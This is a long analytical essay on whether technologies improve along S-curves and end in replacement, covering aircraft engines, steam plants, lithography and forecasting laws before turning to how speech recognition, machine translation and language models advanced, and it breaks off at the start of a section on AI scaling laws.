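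A turbofan's fan does much the same work as a propeller, but its blades don't run into the same limit. An open propeller meets air at the full speed of the aircraft, while a turbofan's intake slows the air before it reaches the fan, and the casing around the fan reduces losses at the blade tips. Designers could therefore return to accelerating a large mass of air only slightly, which is what makes a propeller economical, without losing the jet's speed. However, the engine has to be wide, which adds drag and may stop it from fitting under a low wing.

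The turbofan was a development of the jet engine, since a gas turbine still drove the aircraft by throwing air backwards. It improved fuel consumption rather than speed. Today's airliners cruise at roughly 900 km/h, about the same speed as the Boeing 707s of around 1960, but burn far less fuel per passenger. Better fans account for only part of this reduction. Much of the rest comes from hotter, more efficient engine cores, lighter structures and better wings.

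Airliners stopped getting faster because drag on the wings and body climbs steeply just below the speed of sound. Engineers knew how to get past this, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned a great deal of fuel for the few people on board, and airlines didn't replace it with another supersonic aircraft. Jet airliners have kept improving in fuel use per passenger since their speed levelled off around 1960, which a plot of speed alone would not show.

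### The air-speed record

Lienhard calculated that flight speeds had increased about tenfold every thirty years. The fastest air-breathing aircraft in his table, the Lockheed YF-12A, flew at 2,070 mph (3,331 km/h) in 1965. At that rate, aircraft would have reached 17,500 mph by about 1993. That is roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit, and anything faster in level flight would rise away from the Earth unless something held it down. The trend therefore had less than thirty years left, but it stopped almost at once, and the record is only about 5 per cent faster than the YF-12A's speed.

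The Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft closely related to the YF-12A, set the record of about 3,500 km/h with two turbojets that had afterburners, which burn extra fuel behind the turbine. Astral Codex Ten makes the common mistake of attributing the record to ramjets, which it says had reached their limit.

A ramjet has no compressor and no turbine. It relies on its forward motion to compress the air, so it can't start from rest. In an ideal intake, the pressure rises by

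(1 + 0.2 *M*²)<sup>3.5</sup>

where *M* is the Mach number. That is a rise of only 3 per cent at Mach 0.2, the lowest speed at which the USAF Test Pilot School says a ramjet will usually run at all. At Mach 3.3, the speed of the record, the pressure rises more than fiftyfold. The confusion is understandable, because at top speed the SR-71's intakes did most of the compression and some of the air bypassed much of the compressor. But the compressor and turbine kept turning, and the aircraft took off from a runway with the same engines.

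Heat makes it hard to go much faster. Air at −56°C that comes to rest against an aircraft flying at Mach 3.3 heats up to about 415°C. At twice that speed it would reach roughly 1,800°C. A turbojet's compressor heats the air further, which leaves less room to add heat from fuel before the turbine blades become too weak. The limit is a practical one. The USAF Test Pilot School describes the boundary at high altitude as the speed at which the extra structural weight needed to resist heat becomes excessive, and expects better materials to raise it.

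There were also other ways to go faster. Ramjets become more attractive than turbojets at about Mach 3. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown much faster, though its speed doesn't count for this record because a bomber carried it into the air. But governments did not pay for a faster aircraft that could take off by itself, because they had satellites for photography and missiles to carry weapons.

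Passengers had even less reason to pay for more speed. A flight of 5,500 km takes about 6.1 hours at 900 km/h, 3.1 hours at 1,800 km/h and 1.5 hours at 3,600 km/h, so the first doubling of speed saves about three hours and the second about an hour and a half. With another four hours spent queuing and travelling to and from the airports, the whole journey would still take five and a half hours in an aircraft as fast as the SR-71.

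## How often do technologies follow an S-curve that ends in replacement?

Locomotives, ships and aircraft engines are only three cases, and historians write about them largely because a newer technology replaced the old one. Foster proposed the S-curve as a general pattern for technologies, so testing it requires a larger sample that includes technologies that have not been replaced.

### What Foster's theory predicts

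Foster plotted performance against the effort firms had put into a technology, rather than time. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) restates his explanation of the S-curve's shape, which is close to Murray's. Firms first explore a technology, then exploit what they have learned until the technology nears its limits.

Foster also thought that a technology's limit could be predicted from physics. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites his example of sailing ships, whose speed is limited because sails can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion.

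Gans and colleagues find a paradox in this theory. Managers' decisions to explore first and exploit later shape the curve, yet managers treat it as a given and plan around it. Their example is two electric-car firms that relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around the batteries of the late 2000s, with stations that swapped an empty battery for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla began with an expensive car, whose buyers could afford a poor battery, and kept developing the technology. Between 2010 and 2018 the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90 per cent.

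A plot of Better Place's results would have flattened early for reasons unrelated to chemistry. But Gans and colleagues go too far when they suggest that strategy, rather than physics, limits long-term performance. Chemistry limits the yield of phthalic anhydride to 1.16 pounds per pound of naphthalene, whatever strategy a company chooses.

### Fourteen technologies over six centuries

Lienhard published his measurements seven years before Foster's book. He assumed that engineers and their customers expect about the same proportional improvement in every working lifetime, which he took to be thirty years. Performance then follows

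*Q* = *Q*<sub>0</sub> × *n*<sup>(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)/30</sup>

where *Q*<sub>0</sub> is performance in the starting year *t*<sub>0</sub> and *n* is the gain over thirty years. He estimated *n* for fourteen technologies, using his own data for five, the Guinness Book of World Records for four and other researchers' work for the rest. The table shows six of them, with his gains converted to yearly rates in the last column.

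| Technology | Measure | Period | Gain per 30 years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 2.1% |
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 2.3% |
| Steam power plants | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 3.1% |
| Incandescent lamps | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4-fold | 6.4% |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1-fold | 8.0% |
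| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 2 billion-fold | 104% |

Lienhard concluded that a technology improves at a constant exponential rate until engineers complete it or something replaces it. This differs from an S-curve, in which improvement slows well before the end. Land transport is his most striking case, because it kept getting faster at the same rate even after aircraft overtook it soon after the First World War.

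That curve, however, combines several different machines. It starts with steam carriages and locomotives, includes an electric train of 1903, and ends with record-breaking cars, which reached 301 mph in 1935 and, using a jet engine, 614 mph in 1965. Land transport kept its pace partly because engineers kept replacing the vehicle, and the last points on the curve are speeds reached by a lone driver on a salt flat rather than speeds at which passengers travelled.

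The clocks also improved less steadily than the average rate suggests. In Lienhard's table, the best clock of 1758 was wrong by 0.102 seconds a day, and the Greenwich Observatory's clock of 1850 was wrong by 0.149 seconds. A straight line drawn through five centuries does not show this period of almost a century without progress.

His rule is also hard to refute because it covers only technologies that people are strongly motivated to improve and that are limited only by ingenuity. He left out bridges and tall buildings because he doubted that anyone cared much about size for its own sake. If progress in a technology slowed, he could say that the technology was complete or that people had lost interest, without having to give up the rule.

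Lienhard found that newer technologies improved faster, and he extrapolated this trend too. He calculated that devices invented in 1979 should improve 5 million-fold every decade. Computers, the fastest-improving technology in his table, had improved about 10,000-fold per decade.

### Were steam plants complete?

In Lienhard's own data, steam power is the technology whose improvement slowed. The line he fitted passes 15 per cent efficiency in 1850 and would reach 100 per cent in 1911, so the trend had to end before then. His best later figure is 26.8 per cent in 1902, when the line predicts about 75 per cent. Between 1843 and 1902, efficiency rose about 1.4-fold every thirty years, instead of the 2.5-fold of the fitted line.

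He wrote that human ingenuity could never again improve it significantly. Yet the best coal-fired steam plants now turn a little under half of their fuel's heat into work, mainly because better alloys let engineers use hotter steam at higher pressure. Combined-cycle plants do better still. They burn gas in a gas turbine and use its hot exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. If the gas turbine turns a share η<sub>g</sub> of the heat into work, and the steam turbine turns a share η<sub>s</sub> of the remaining heat into work, the whole plant's efficiency is

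η = η<sub>g</sub> + (1 − η<sub>g</sub>) η<sub>s</sub>

If the gas turbine is 40 per cent efficient and the steam turbine 35 per cent, their combined efficiency is 61 per cent, close to what the best plants achieve. Such a plant needs less than half as much fuel energy as the engine of 1902 to do the same work.

Engineers had already used a version of this idea in 1902. Lienhard lists that year's engine as a binary cycle, in which heat from the used steam boils a second fluid that drives another engine.

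Whether the combined-cycle plant developed steam power or replaced it depends on the level of description. In the example above, the gas turbine operates on a different principle from the steam plant and supplies about two thirds of the work, but the steam plant remains as a component.

### Disk drives and lamps

Christensen tested the S-curve as a planning tool in two 1992 papers on computer disk drives. One dealt with components, such as the heads that read and write data. According to Henderson, Christensen concluded that the curve gave firms little guidance about a component's limits, because components often improved dramatically when nobody expected it. Some predictions of a limit were also self-fulfilling, because a firm that thought a component was near its limit moved its money to a competing one, and the old component stopped improving at that firm.

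The other paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), covers new ways of fitting the components together. New firms had an advantage over established ones in this kind of innovation but not in components. The main examples were smaller drives, which were worse on the industry's usual measure because they held less data than the large drives of their day. They sold because they fitted into smaller computers, and in time they held enough data for larger machines too. Their replacement of the old drives did not depend on the old drives reaching a limit.

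Christensen later built on this research to develop his theory of disruptive innovation, which describes how products that start in a neglected market displace established ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* found that scholars had seldom tested the theory outside a few case studies, and that the few published quantitative tests did not confirm it. The disk drive industry is therefore good evidence that replacement can happen this way, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

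In 2005, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes not at all.

Their later work on lighting includes an example. Gas-discharge lamps, which pass a current through a gas, stopped improving for many years, and arc-discharge lamps overtook them. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Someone who mistook the plateau for the top of an S-curve would have given up on a technology that later regained the lead.

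Some of the steps may come from the data, since firms release better products at intervals and a graph of the best product on sale will always rise in steps. But that can't explain a pause of two decades. The stalls look more like those in the model by McNerney and colleagues, where one component that is hard to improve holds up progress.

### A limit that kept moving

Chip makers use optical lithography to print circuits. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist), then shine light through a patterned plate (the mask) to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Finer patterns give faster chips. Experts began confidently predicting the end of this method in 1977, and Henderson studied why they were wrong. She interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected the costs and sales of every development project from 1962 to 1986.

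The experts had a sound formula. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

resolution = *k*<sub>1</sub> × λ / *NA*

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* is the numerical aperture (a measure of the size of the lens) and *k*<sub>1</sub> depends on the resist and on how well the manufacturer controls the process. A bigger lens prints finer features, but it also keeps the image sharp over a smaller distance above and below the wafer's surface. This distance, the depth of focus, is

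depth of focus = 0.5 × λ / *NA*²

In the early 1980s manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With *k*<sub>1</sub> at 1, this requires an *NA* of 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167, at any wavelength. Lenses with a higher *NA* did not seem useful, so the only way to improve resolution was to shorten the wavelength. Experts thought 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) was about the shortest they could use.

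Henderson's figures show what happened to the limit as each assumption changed. The results in the last column follow from the resolution formula.

| What changed | λ (micrometres) | *NA* | *k*<sub>1</sub> | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Shortest practical wavelength | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
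| Better resists and control, in production | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The same, in the laboratory | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Lenses improved because the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s. Their customers then learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the resolution instead of three times as large, which tripled the largest useful aperture. The formula held throughout, but experts had treated a working habit of chip factories as a law of optics.

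Firms spent heavily on replacements in the meantime. According to Henderson, IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography. SemiWiki, a trade blog, blames the failure of X-rays mainly on the false belief that light could not print features below 0.25 micrometres. X-ray machines also needed a particle accelerator to produce the rays and masks with details as small as the circuit's, whereas optical machines could shrink the image of a larger mask. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they had to print features of about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying.

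Electron beams had seemed even more promising. Pease recalls that researchers used them to draw lines less than 0.1 micrometres wide in 1960, decades before light could do this. But a beam narrow enough to draw fine lines covers a wafer too slowly for mass production. Electron beams ended up making the masks for optical machines, which helped the older technology improve. Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. That is too strict as a general rule, since diesel locomotives replaced steam ones despite being only about three or four times as efficient.

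In 1994 Henderson reported that experts had revised their estimate of optical lithography's limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years, but they were wrong again. Under a later industry roadmap, which Resor describes in the trade press, chip makers would use optical lithography down to 0.13 micrometres and then switch to electrons, ions, X-rays or extreme ultraviolet light. Larger lenses and light with a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres soon made that plan obsolete too. Chip makers eventually began using extreme ultraviolet, with a wavelength of 0.0135 micrometres, in large-scale production around 2019. It needs mirrors instead of lenses and a very different light source, but it still projects the image of a mask onto a resist.

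Henderson concludes that it may be fundamentally misleading to think a technology's internal structure determines its limits. Her evidence supports the narrower claim that a formula from physics gives a reliable limit only if the numbers put into it are physical constants. The molecular weights of naphthalene and its product are constants, but the aperture of 0.167 depended on the machines and factories of the time.

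### Smooth progress through changing designs

Studies that follow a job through many designs usually find no S-curve at all. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas for predicting the cost of a technology against records from many industries, in what MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* calls the first direct quantitative comparison. Two formulas did well. One generalises Moore's law, so that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

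*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub> × exp(−*mt*)

The other is Wright's law, where cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub> × *x*<sup>−*w*</sup>

Here *x* is total production as a multiple of its starting value, and *m* and *w* set the speed of the decline. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the study's finding that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind".

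Their similar accuracy is unsurprising, because if total production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then *x* = exp(*gt*), and Wright's law turns into Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found the same small advantage for Wright's law in later tests, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. Neither formula includes a limit on how far a technology can improve.

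In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) added random shocks to the generalised Moore's law and tested it on 53 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at past dates, then compared the errors with those their model predicted. The model, which again had no ceiling, described the size of the errors well for many technologies and time horizons.

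*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews a comparison of expert judgement and trend formulas for six energy technologies, in which every method predicted slower cost reductions than actually occurred. If technologies commonly flattened soon after a forecast, trend formulas would tend to predict too much progress instead. The review also covers a test that fitted Moore's law to data on computer processors up to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later transistor counts fell within the predicted range, though four years is a short test of a trend that had already lasted more than forty.

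These results are compatible with S-curves for single designs. Suppose that each design has ten times the ceiling of the one before, and that a new design takes over every twenty years. Each design's improvement slows and then stops, but the best performance available rises tenfold every twenty years, or about 12 per cent a year. The switches between designs are hard to see on a graph that covers a long period.

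Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, reached a similar interpretation from 28 areas of technology. They defined each area by the job it does and the body of knowledge it uses, so an area is broader than one design but narrower than all the technologies that do the same job. Performance in all 28 rose roughly exponentially with time. They suggested that Moore's law suits long records that combine many designs, while learning curves like Wright's may be more relevant to one design in one factory.

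A smooth exponential therefore doesn't show whether a technology needed replacing, because it could come from a long series of replacements, from one design that kept improving, or from both. It also doesn't guarantee that the next design will arrive on time. The air-speed record, for example, rose through several kinds of engine and then stopped rising when nobody paid for another kind.

### Four ways it can end

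Technologies are sometimes replaced when they reach a limit. Lithography contains a case, though at a lower level than Henderson's experts had in mind. The standard machines of the late 1970s projected the mask's image with mirrors, and it was very difficult to raise their aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, introduced in 1978, could reach higher apertures and took over the market. The propeller on fast aircraft is a similar case.

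But many technologies lose to a rival while they still have room to improve, as the steam locomotive and the mechanical clock did. Henderson cites a 1985 study by James Utterback and Linsu Kim that found that household iceboxes improved dramatically when electric refrigerators appeared. Gas lighting also improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Thomas Edison's young electric company.

Engineers may instead renew a technology part by part, so that it keeps its name and basic principle but little of its original hardware. In optical lithography, they replaced dozens of components, including lenses, resists and light sources, without replacing the technology as a whole.

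Sometimes progress stops and no successor appears. Balloonists rose to 84 feet on 15 October 1783 and to 9,000 feet by 1 December. Lienhard writes that little more was possible for the next century and a half, until people had breathing equipment. That exaggerates the stall, because the British meteorologist James Glaisher reached about 29,000 feet in 1862. But he lost consciousness there, which confirms that the limit was the passengers' need for oxygen. The balloon itself could go higher, so people needed an oxygen supply rather than a better way to fly.

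An old technology may stay in use for a long time even after a successful replacement. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, point out that some customers use both, so a firm need not choose between them. Piston engines, for instance, still power small aircraft, although they lost the airliner market long ago.

None of these studies gives the share of technologies that end in each way. A percentage would depend heavily on how broadly a technology is defined. For example, the switch from mirrors to lenses is a replacement in a list of lithography machines but doesn't appear in a list of ways to make chips.

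### Which technologies get studied

Samples of technologies also make replacement look more common than it is. Histories of technology feature the turbojet because it displaced something, while few people write about a tool that stopped improving fifty years ago and still does its job. A business school that collects cases of firms ruined by new technology introduces the same bias, because firms that ignored a new technology and came to no harm don't make good cases.

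Large databases have a different bias, because people are more likely to keep performance records for technologies that improve noticeably. Researchers need decades of these records to calculate a rate of improvement. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) note that reliable measurements existed for only a little over 30 areas of technology, which covered less than 15 per cent of United States patents.

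Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate how fast 1,757 areas of technology improve. According to ITIF (2020), the estimates range from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 288.8 per cent for one kind of network software, and more than 60 per cent of the areas improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year. These estimates suggest that most technologies improve far more slowly than computer chips. But they are predictions from patents rather than measurements of performance, so they can't show which technologies have levelled off.

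Henderson's study also has a selection problem, since she chose lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long. For a better test, researchers could list every technology that experts in, say, 1980 believed to be near its limit, including the dull ones, and then record what happened to each. They would have to compile the list from documents of the time, because people remember a spectacularly wrong forecast much better than one that came true.

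## Has AI advanced by improving its methods or by replacing them?

Speech recognition and machine translation are good cases for examining whether AI has advanced by improving its methods or by replacing them. The tasks have stayed the same for decades, and researchers have often scored rival methods on the same test. In both fields, researchers first wrote rules by hand, then fitted statistical models to data, and then trained neural networks.

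### From rules to statistics

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set up a six-year project on computers that understand speech. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that nearly all the teams worked with hand-written rules and stored templates of how words sound. Jelinek ran a separate group at IBM, which treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given a sound *A*, IBM's program looked for the string of words *W* with the highest value of

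P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability of hearing *A* if someone says *W*, and the second is the probability that anyone would say *W*. IBM estimated both from data. For the second, the group counted how often each word followed the two words before it in a collection of office correspondence. A linguist at IBM had offered to write a small grammar instead, but never did. Counting words like this is a very simple version of what a large language model does.

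By 1984 IBM could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in nearly real time, if the speaker paused between words. Jelinek considers Dragon, the only statistical system in ARPA's project, clearly the best of the project's systems. He isn't a neutral judge, since IBM later hired the two students who built Dragon, and he gives no error rates. Error rates from IBM and ARPA would be hard to compare anyway, because IBM's first test left about seven likely choices for each next word and ARPA's left only about two. So his account doesn't show whether the rule-based systems had stopped improving.

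In translation, rules lasted much longer. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2018) lists the results of a 2016 competition in translating English into German. In the official ranking, which relied on human judges, a rule-based system from the company PROMT shared fifth to tenth place, while a statistical system from Edinburgh came thirteenth or fourteenth. But the statistical system scored much higher on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human translator's wording, with 28.4 against 23.4 for the rule-based system.

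### Deep networks in speech recognition

By 2010 a standard speech recogniser had two main parts. A hidden Markov model tracked the order and timing of sounds. A Gaussian mixture model described each speech sound with a combination of bell-shaped curves and calculated how well a short slice of the recording matched that sound. Several research groups then replaced the mixture model with a deep neural network, which has many layers between input and output, but kept the hidden Markov model.

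The table shows results from three of these groups, collected in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). The error rates are percentages of words, except for Bing's, which are percentages of whole sentences.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with mixture model | Error with deep network | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
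| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |

For Google Voice Input, the old method had even more training data than the network and still lost.

Like the steam locomotive, the mixture model could still improve when something better overtook it. On Switchboard, its error rate fell to 18.6 per cent when researchers trained it on 2,000 hours of speech, adapted it to each speaker and ran it several times over each recording. This almost matched the network's error rate, but used six and a half times as much data.

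The first networks performed worse than mixture models. Researchers had tried networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) some twenty years earlier, but they lacked the computers and algorithms to train deeper ones. In the Switchboard results that Hinton and colleagues report, a single-layer network had an error rate of 29.4 per cent, higher than the mixture model's. Letting it use neighbouring slices of sound lowered the rate to 25.7 per cent, and a seven-layer network reached 19.6 per cent. Most of the remaining improvement came from better labels for the training speech. The old recognisers supplied these labels, so the new method depended on the old one for a time, as early steamship routes depended on coal delivered by sailing ships.

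After that, engineers kept the neural network and improved it. By 2016 their systems made slightly fewer errors on Switchboard recordings than human transcribers, who got about 5.9 per cent of the words wrong.

### Neural machine translation

A phrase-based translation system learns short phrases and their likely translations from texts people have already translated, then picks the most probable combination. A neural system uses one network to process the whole sentence and produce the translation a word or part of a word at a time.

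The BLEU scores below are for English-to-German translation on a single test set. The phrase-based and neural scores are from Sennrich's 2018 lecture. *Neural Machine Translation*, an earlier lecture (Sennrich, 2016), adds scores for syntax-based systems, which are statistical systems that also use grammatical structure. The 2015 neural system came from Montréal and the others from Edinburgh.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
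|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

Of the three cases, machine translation comes closest to the usual claim. Phrase-based translation gained only 1.2 points in three years, and syntax-based translation gained almost nothing in the last of those years. But four years is a short record, and a stalled technology can start improving again, as lighting and disk drives did.

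The neural system was the worst of the three in 2015 and the best a year later. It had done badly partly because early neural systems had a fixed vocabulary and left a placeholder for any word outside it. Splitting rare words into familiar pieces solved most of this problem. Early neural systems also learned only from translations, whereas statistical systems had long learned from ordinary German text as well. Edinburgh's researchers machine-translated German text into English and trained the network on the resulting pairs. In one of their tests, this extra text raised a neural system's score from 23.6 to 26.5, moving it ahead of a syntax-based system that scored 24.4.

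In Google's own comparison, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the neural system made roughly 60 per cent fewer errors on several popular language pairs than the phrase-based system Google was using. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports a 54 per cent reduction in errors, based on a count of individual mistakes.

Translations improved more in fluency than in accuracy. Human judges scored the English translations from Edinburgh's 2016 system 13 per cent higher for fluency than those from an online translation service, but only 1 per cent higher for conveying the right meaning, according to Sennrich. Neural systems also did poorly in languages with little training data.

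### What has changed since the transformer

Most neural translators in 2016 were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates a running summary of what it has read. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns what to keep in the summary and what to discard. The transformer, introduced in 2017, dropped the running summary and used attention to look back at the earlier text directly. It was a replacement at the level of network design, because it handles context on a different principle.

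Scaling didn't change the operating principle, because a larger transformer trained on more text still predicts the next piece of text in the same way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

Human feedback changed what developers trained the network to do. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then uses its predictions as scores. The model now produces text that people like rather than just probable text. But developers still start with pretraining, and the model still writes one piece at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates this change, and the chatbots that came with it, to 2022.

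The same essay dates reasoning models to 2024. These models write out their working at length before they answer, and reinforcement learning rewards working that ends in a correct answer. An automatic check could now replace human preferences as the source of the reward, and a model could use more computation on a harder question. The network itself did not have to change. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came entirely from later training, which would make it development in the strictest sense.

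Tool use changes the system outside the network. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a short program, then ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The complete system therefore contains hand-written rules again, now as one component. A calculator program, for instance, multiplies two large numbers by fixed rules instead of predicting the digits.

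### Hybrid designs

Some recent models do change the network. In a standard transformer, attention compares each piece of text with every earlier piece, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention and a related design called Mamba avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary, much as the LSTM did. But a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text.

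Hybrid models combine standard attention with layers that use less memory, such as linear attention. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, is one example, and *HydraHead* (2026) cites another, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which combines Mamba with a transformer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that standard attention looks up information in the earlier text, while linear attention helps determine what to look for. This suggests that linear attention does more than save memory, but that it has not replaced standard attention for looking up information.

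*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several methods for turning a trained transformer into a hybrid. Developers who convert a model this way are replacing a part, as shipbuilders did when they put a compound engine into a steamer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the internal design of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much that design has changed.

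### Where the efficiency gains came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which changes made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It measures the gain from a new method by how much less computation the method needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 100 units to predict text with a certain accuracy and the new one needs 20, the gain is fivefold. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold over these years.

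Researchers began with a small transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most had each saved less than half of the computation. Even including the switch from the LSTM, all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain in small models. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain, so some of the improvements overlapped.

This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. They therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gain grew with scale. For both designs the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed

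loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where *C* is the computation used in training, *A* is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To match a transformer trained with computation *C*, an LSTM therefore needs an amount proportional to *C*<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or *C*<sup>1.39</sup>. The transformer's advantage grows as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in computation.

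Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, and obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between size of model and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply together. On these figures, replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for most of the progress. But in the experiments the LSTM was still improving with more computation, though more slowly than the transformer.

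The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes an earlier version of the result for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of computation. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the two largest changes still accounted for most of it. They also concede that researchers have spent far more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

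In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of model designs and public text collections, with one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice. Better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

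The two studies seem to disagree about whether design matters because they cover different periods. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the largest gain in the other study came before their first year. Together, the results suggest that one large replacement was followed by years of smaller improvements, with much of the later gain coming from data. Patel and Han add that the newer designs may have been useful mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure. They also suspect that carefully chosen text matters less for large models.

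Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs rather than refining existing ones. Their evidence is thin. It rests largely on a single switch from one design to another and covers only the efficiency of pretraining up to 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning and tool use, which have brought large gains since then without a new kind of network.

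### One history at several levels

Astral Codex Ten arranges AI methods in a family tree, in which today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with one another and a much older one with all other neural networks. The number of replacements depends on the level of the tree at which one counts them. At the level of the neural network, all the work in speech and translation since about 2016 has been development. Engineers changed the layers, the training and the data, but the systems still worked by adjusting a network's parameters.

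Among network designs, the transformer replaced the recurrent network, and hybrid designs now replace some of the transformer's attention layers with other kinds of layers. Training methods have mostly accumulated. Developers added training on human feedback and on checked answers to pretraining, and kept all three.

The measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same date, so the rate of progress relative to that transformer is zero.

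Astral Codex Ten also claims that new methods have let scaling continue after the old ones stopped turning scale into results efficiently. Phrase-based translation may fit that description. Mixture models in speech and LSTMs fit it less well, because the mixture models were still improving with more data, and LSTMs with more computation, when researchers moved to better methods.

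## Are present AI methods near a practical limit?

Developers improve the strongest AI models largely by scaling them up. Whether this approach is near a practical limit depends on how much models improve with extra scale, and on whether those gains have recently shrunk.

### What scaling buys

Researchers describe the return on scaling in pretraining with a formula called a scaling law:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*b*</sup>

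*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model trains on. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, which was 1.9 in Gundlach and colleagues' formula. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models of different sizes.

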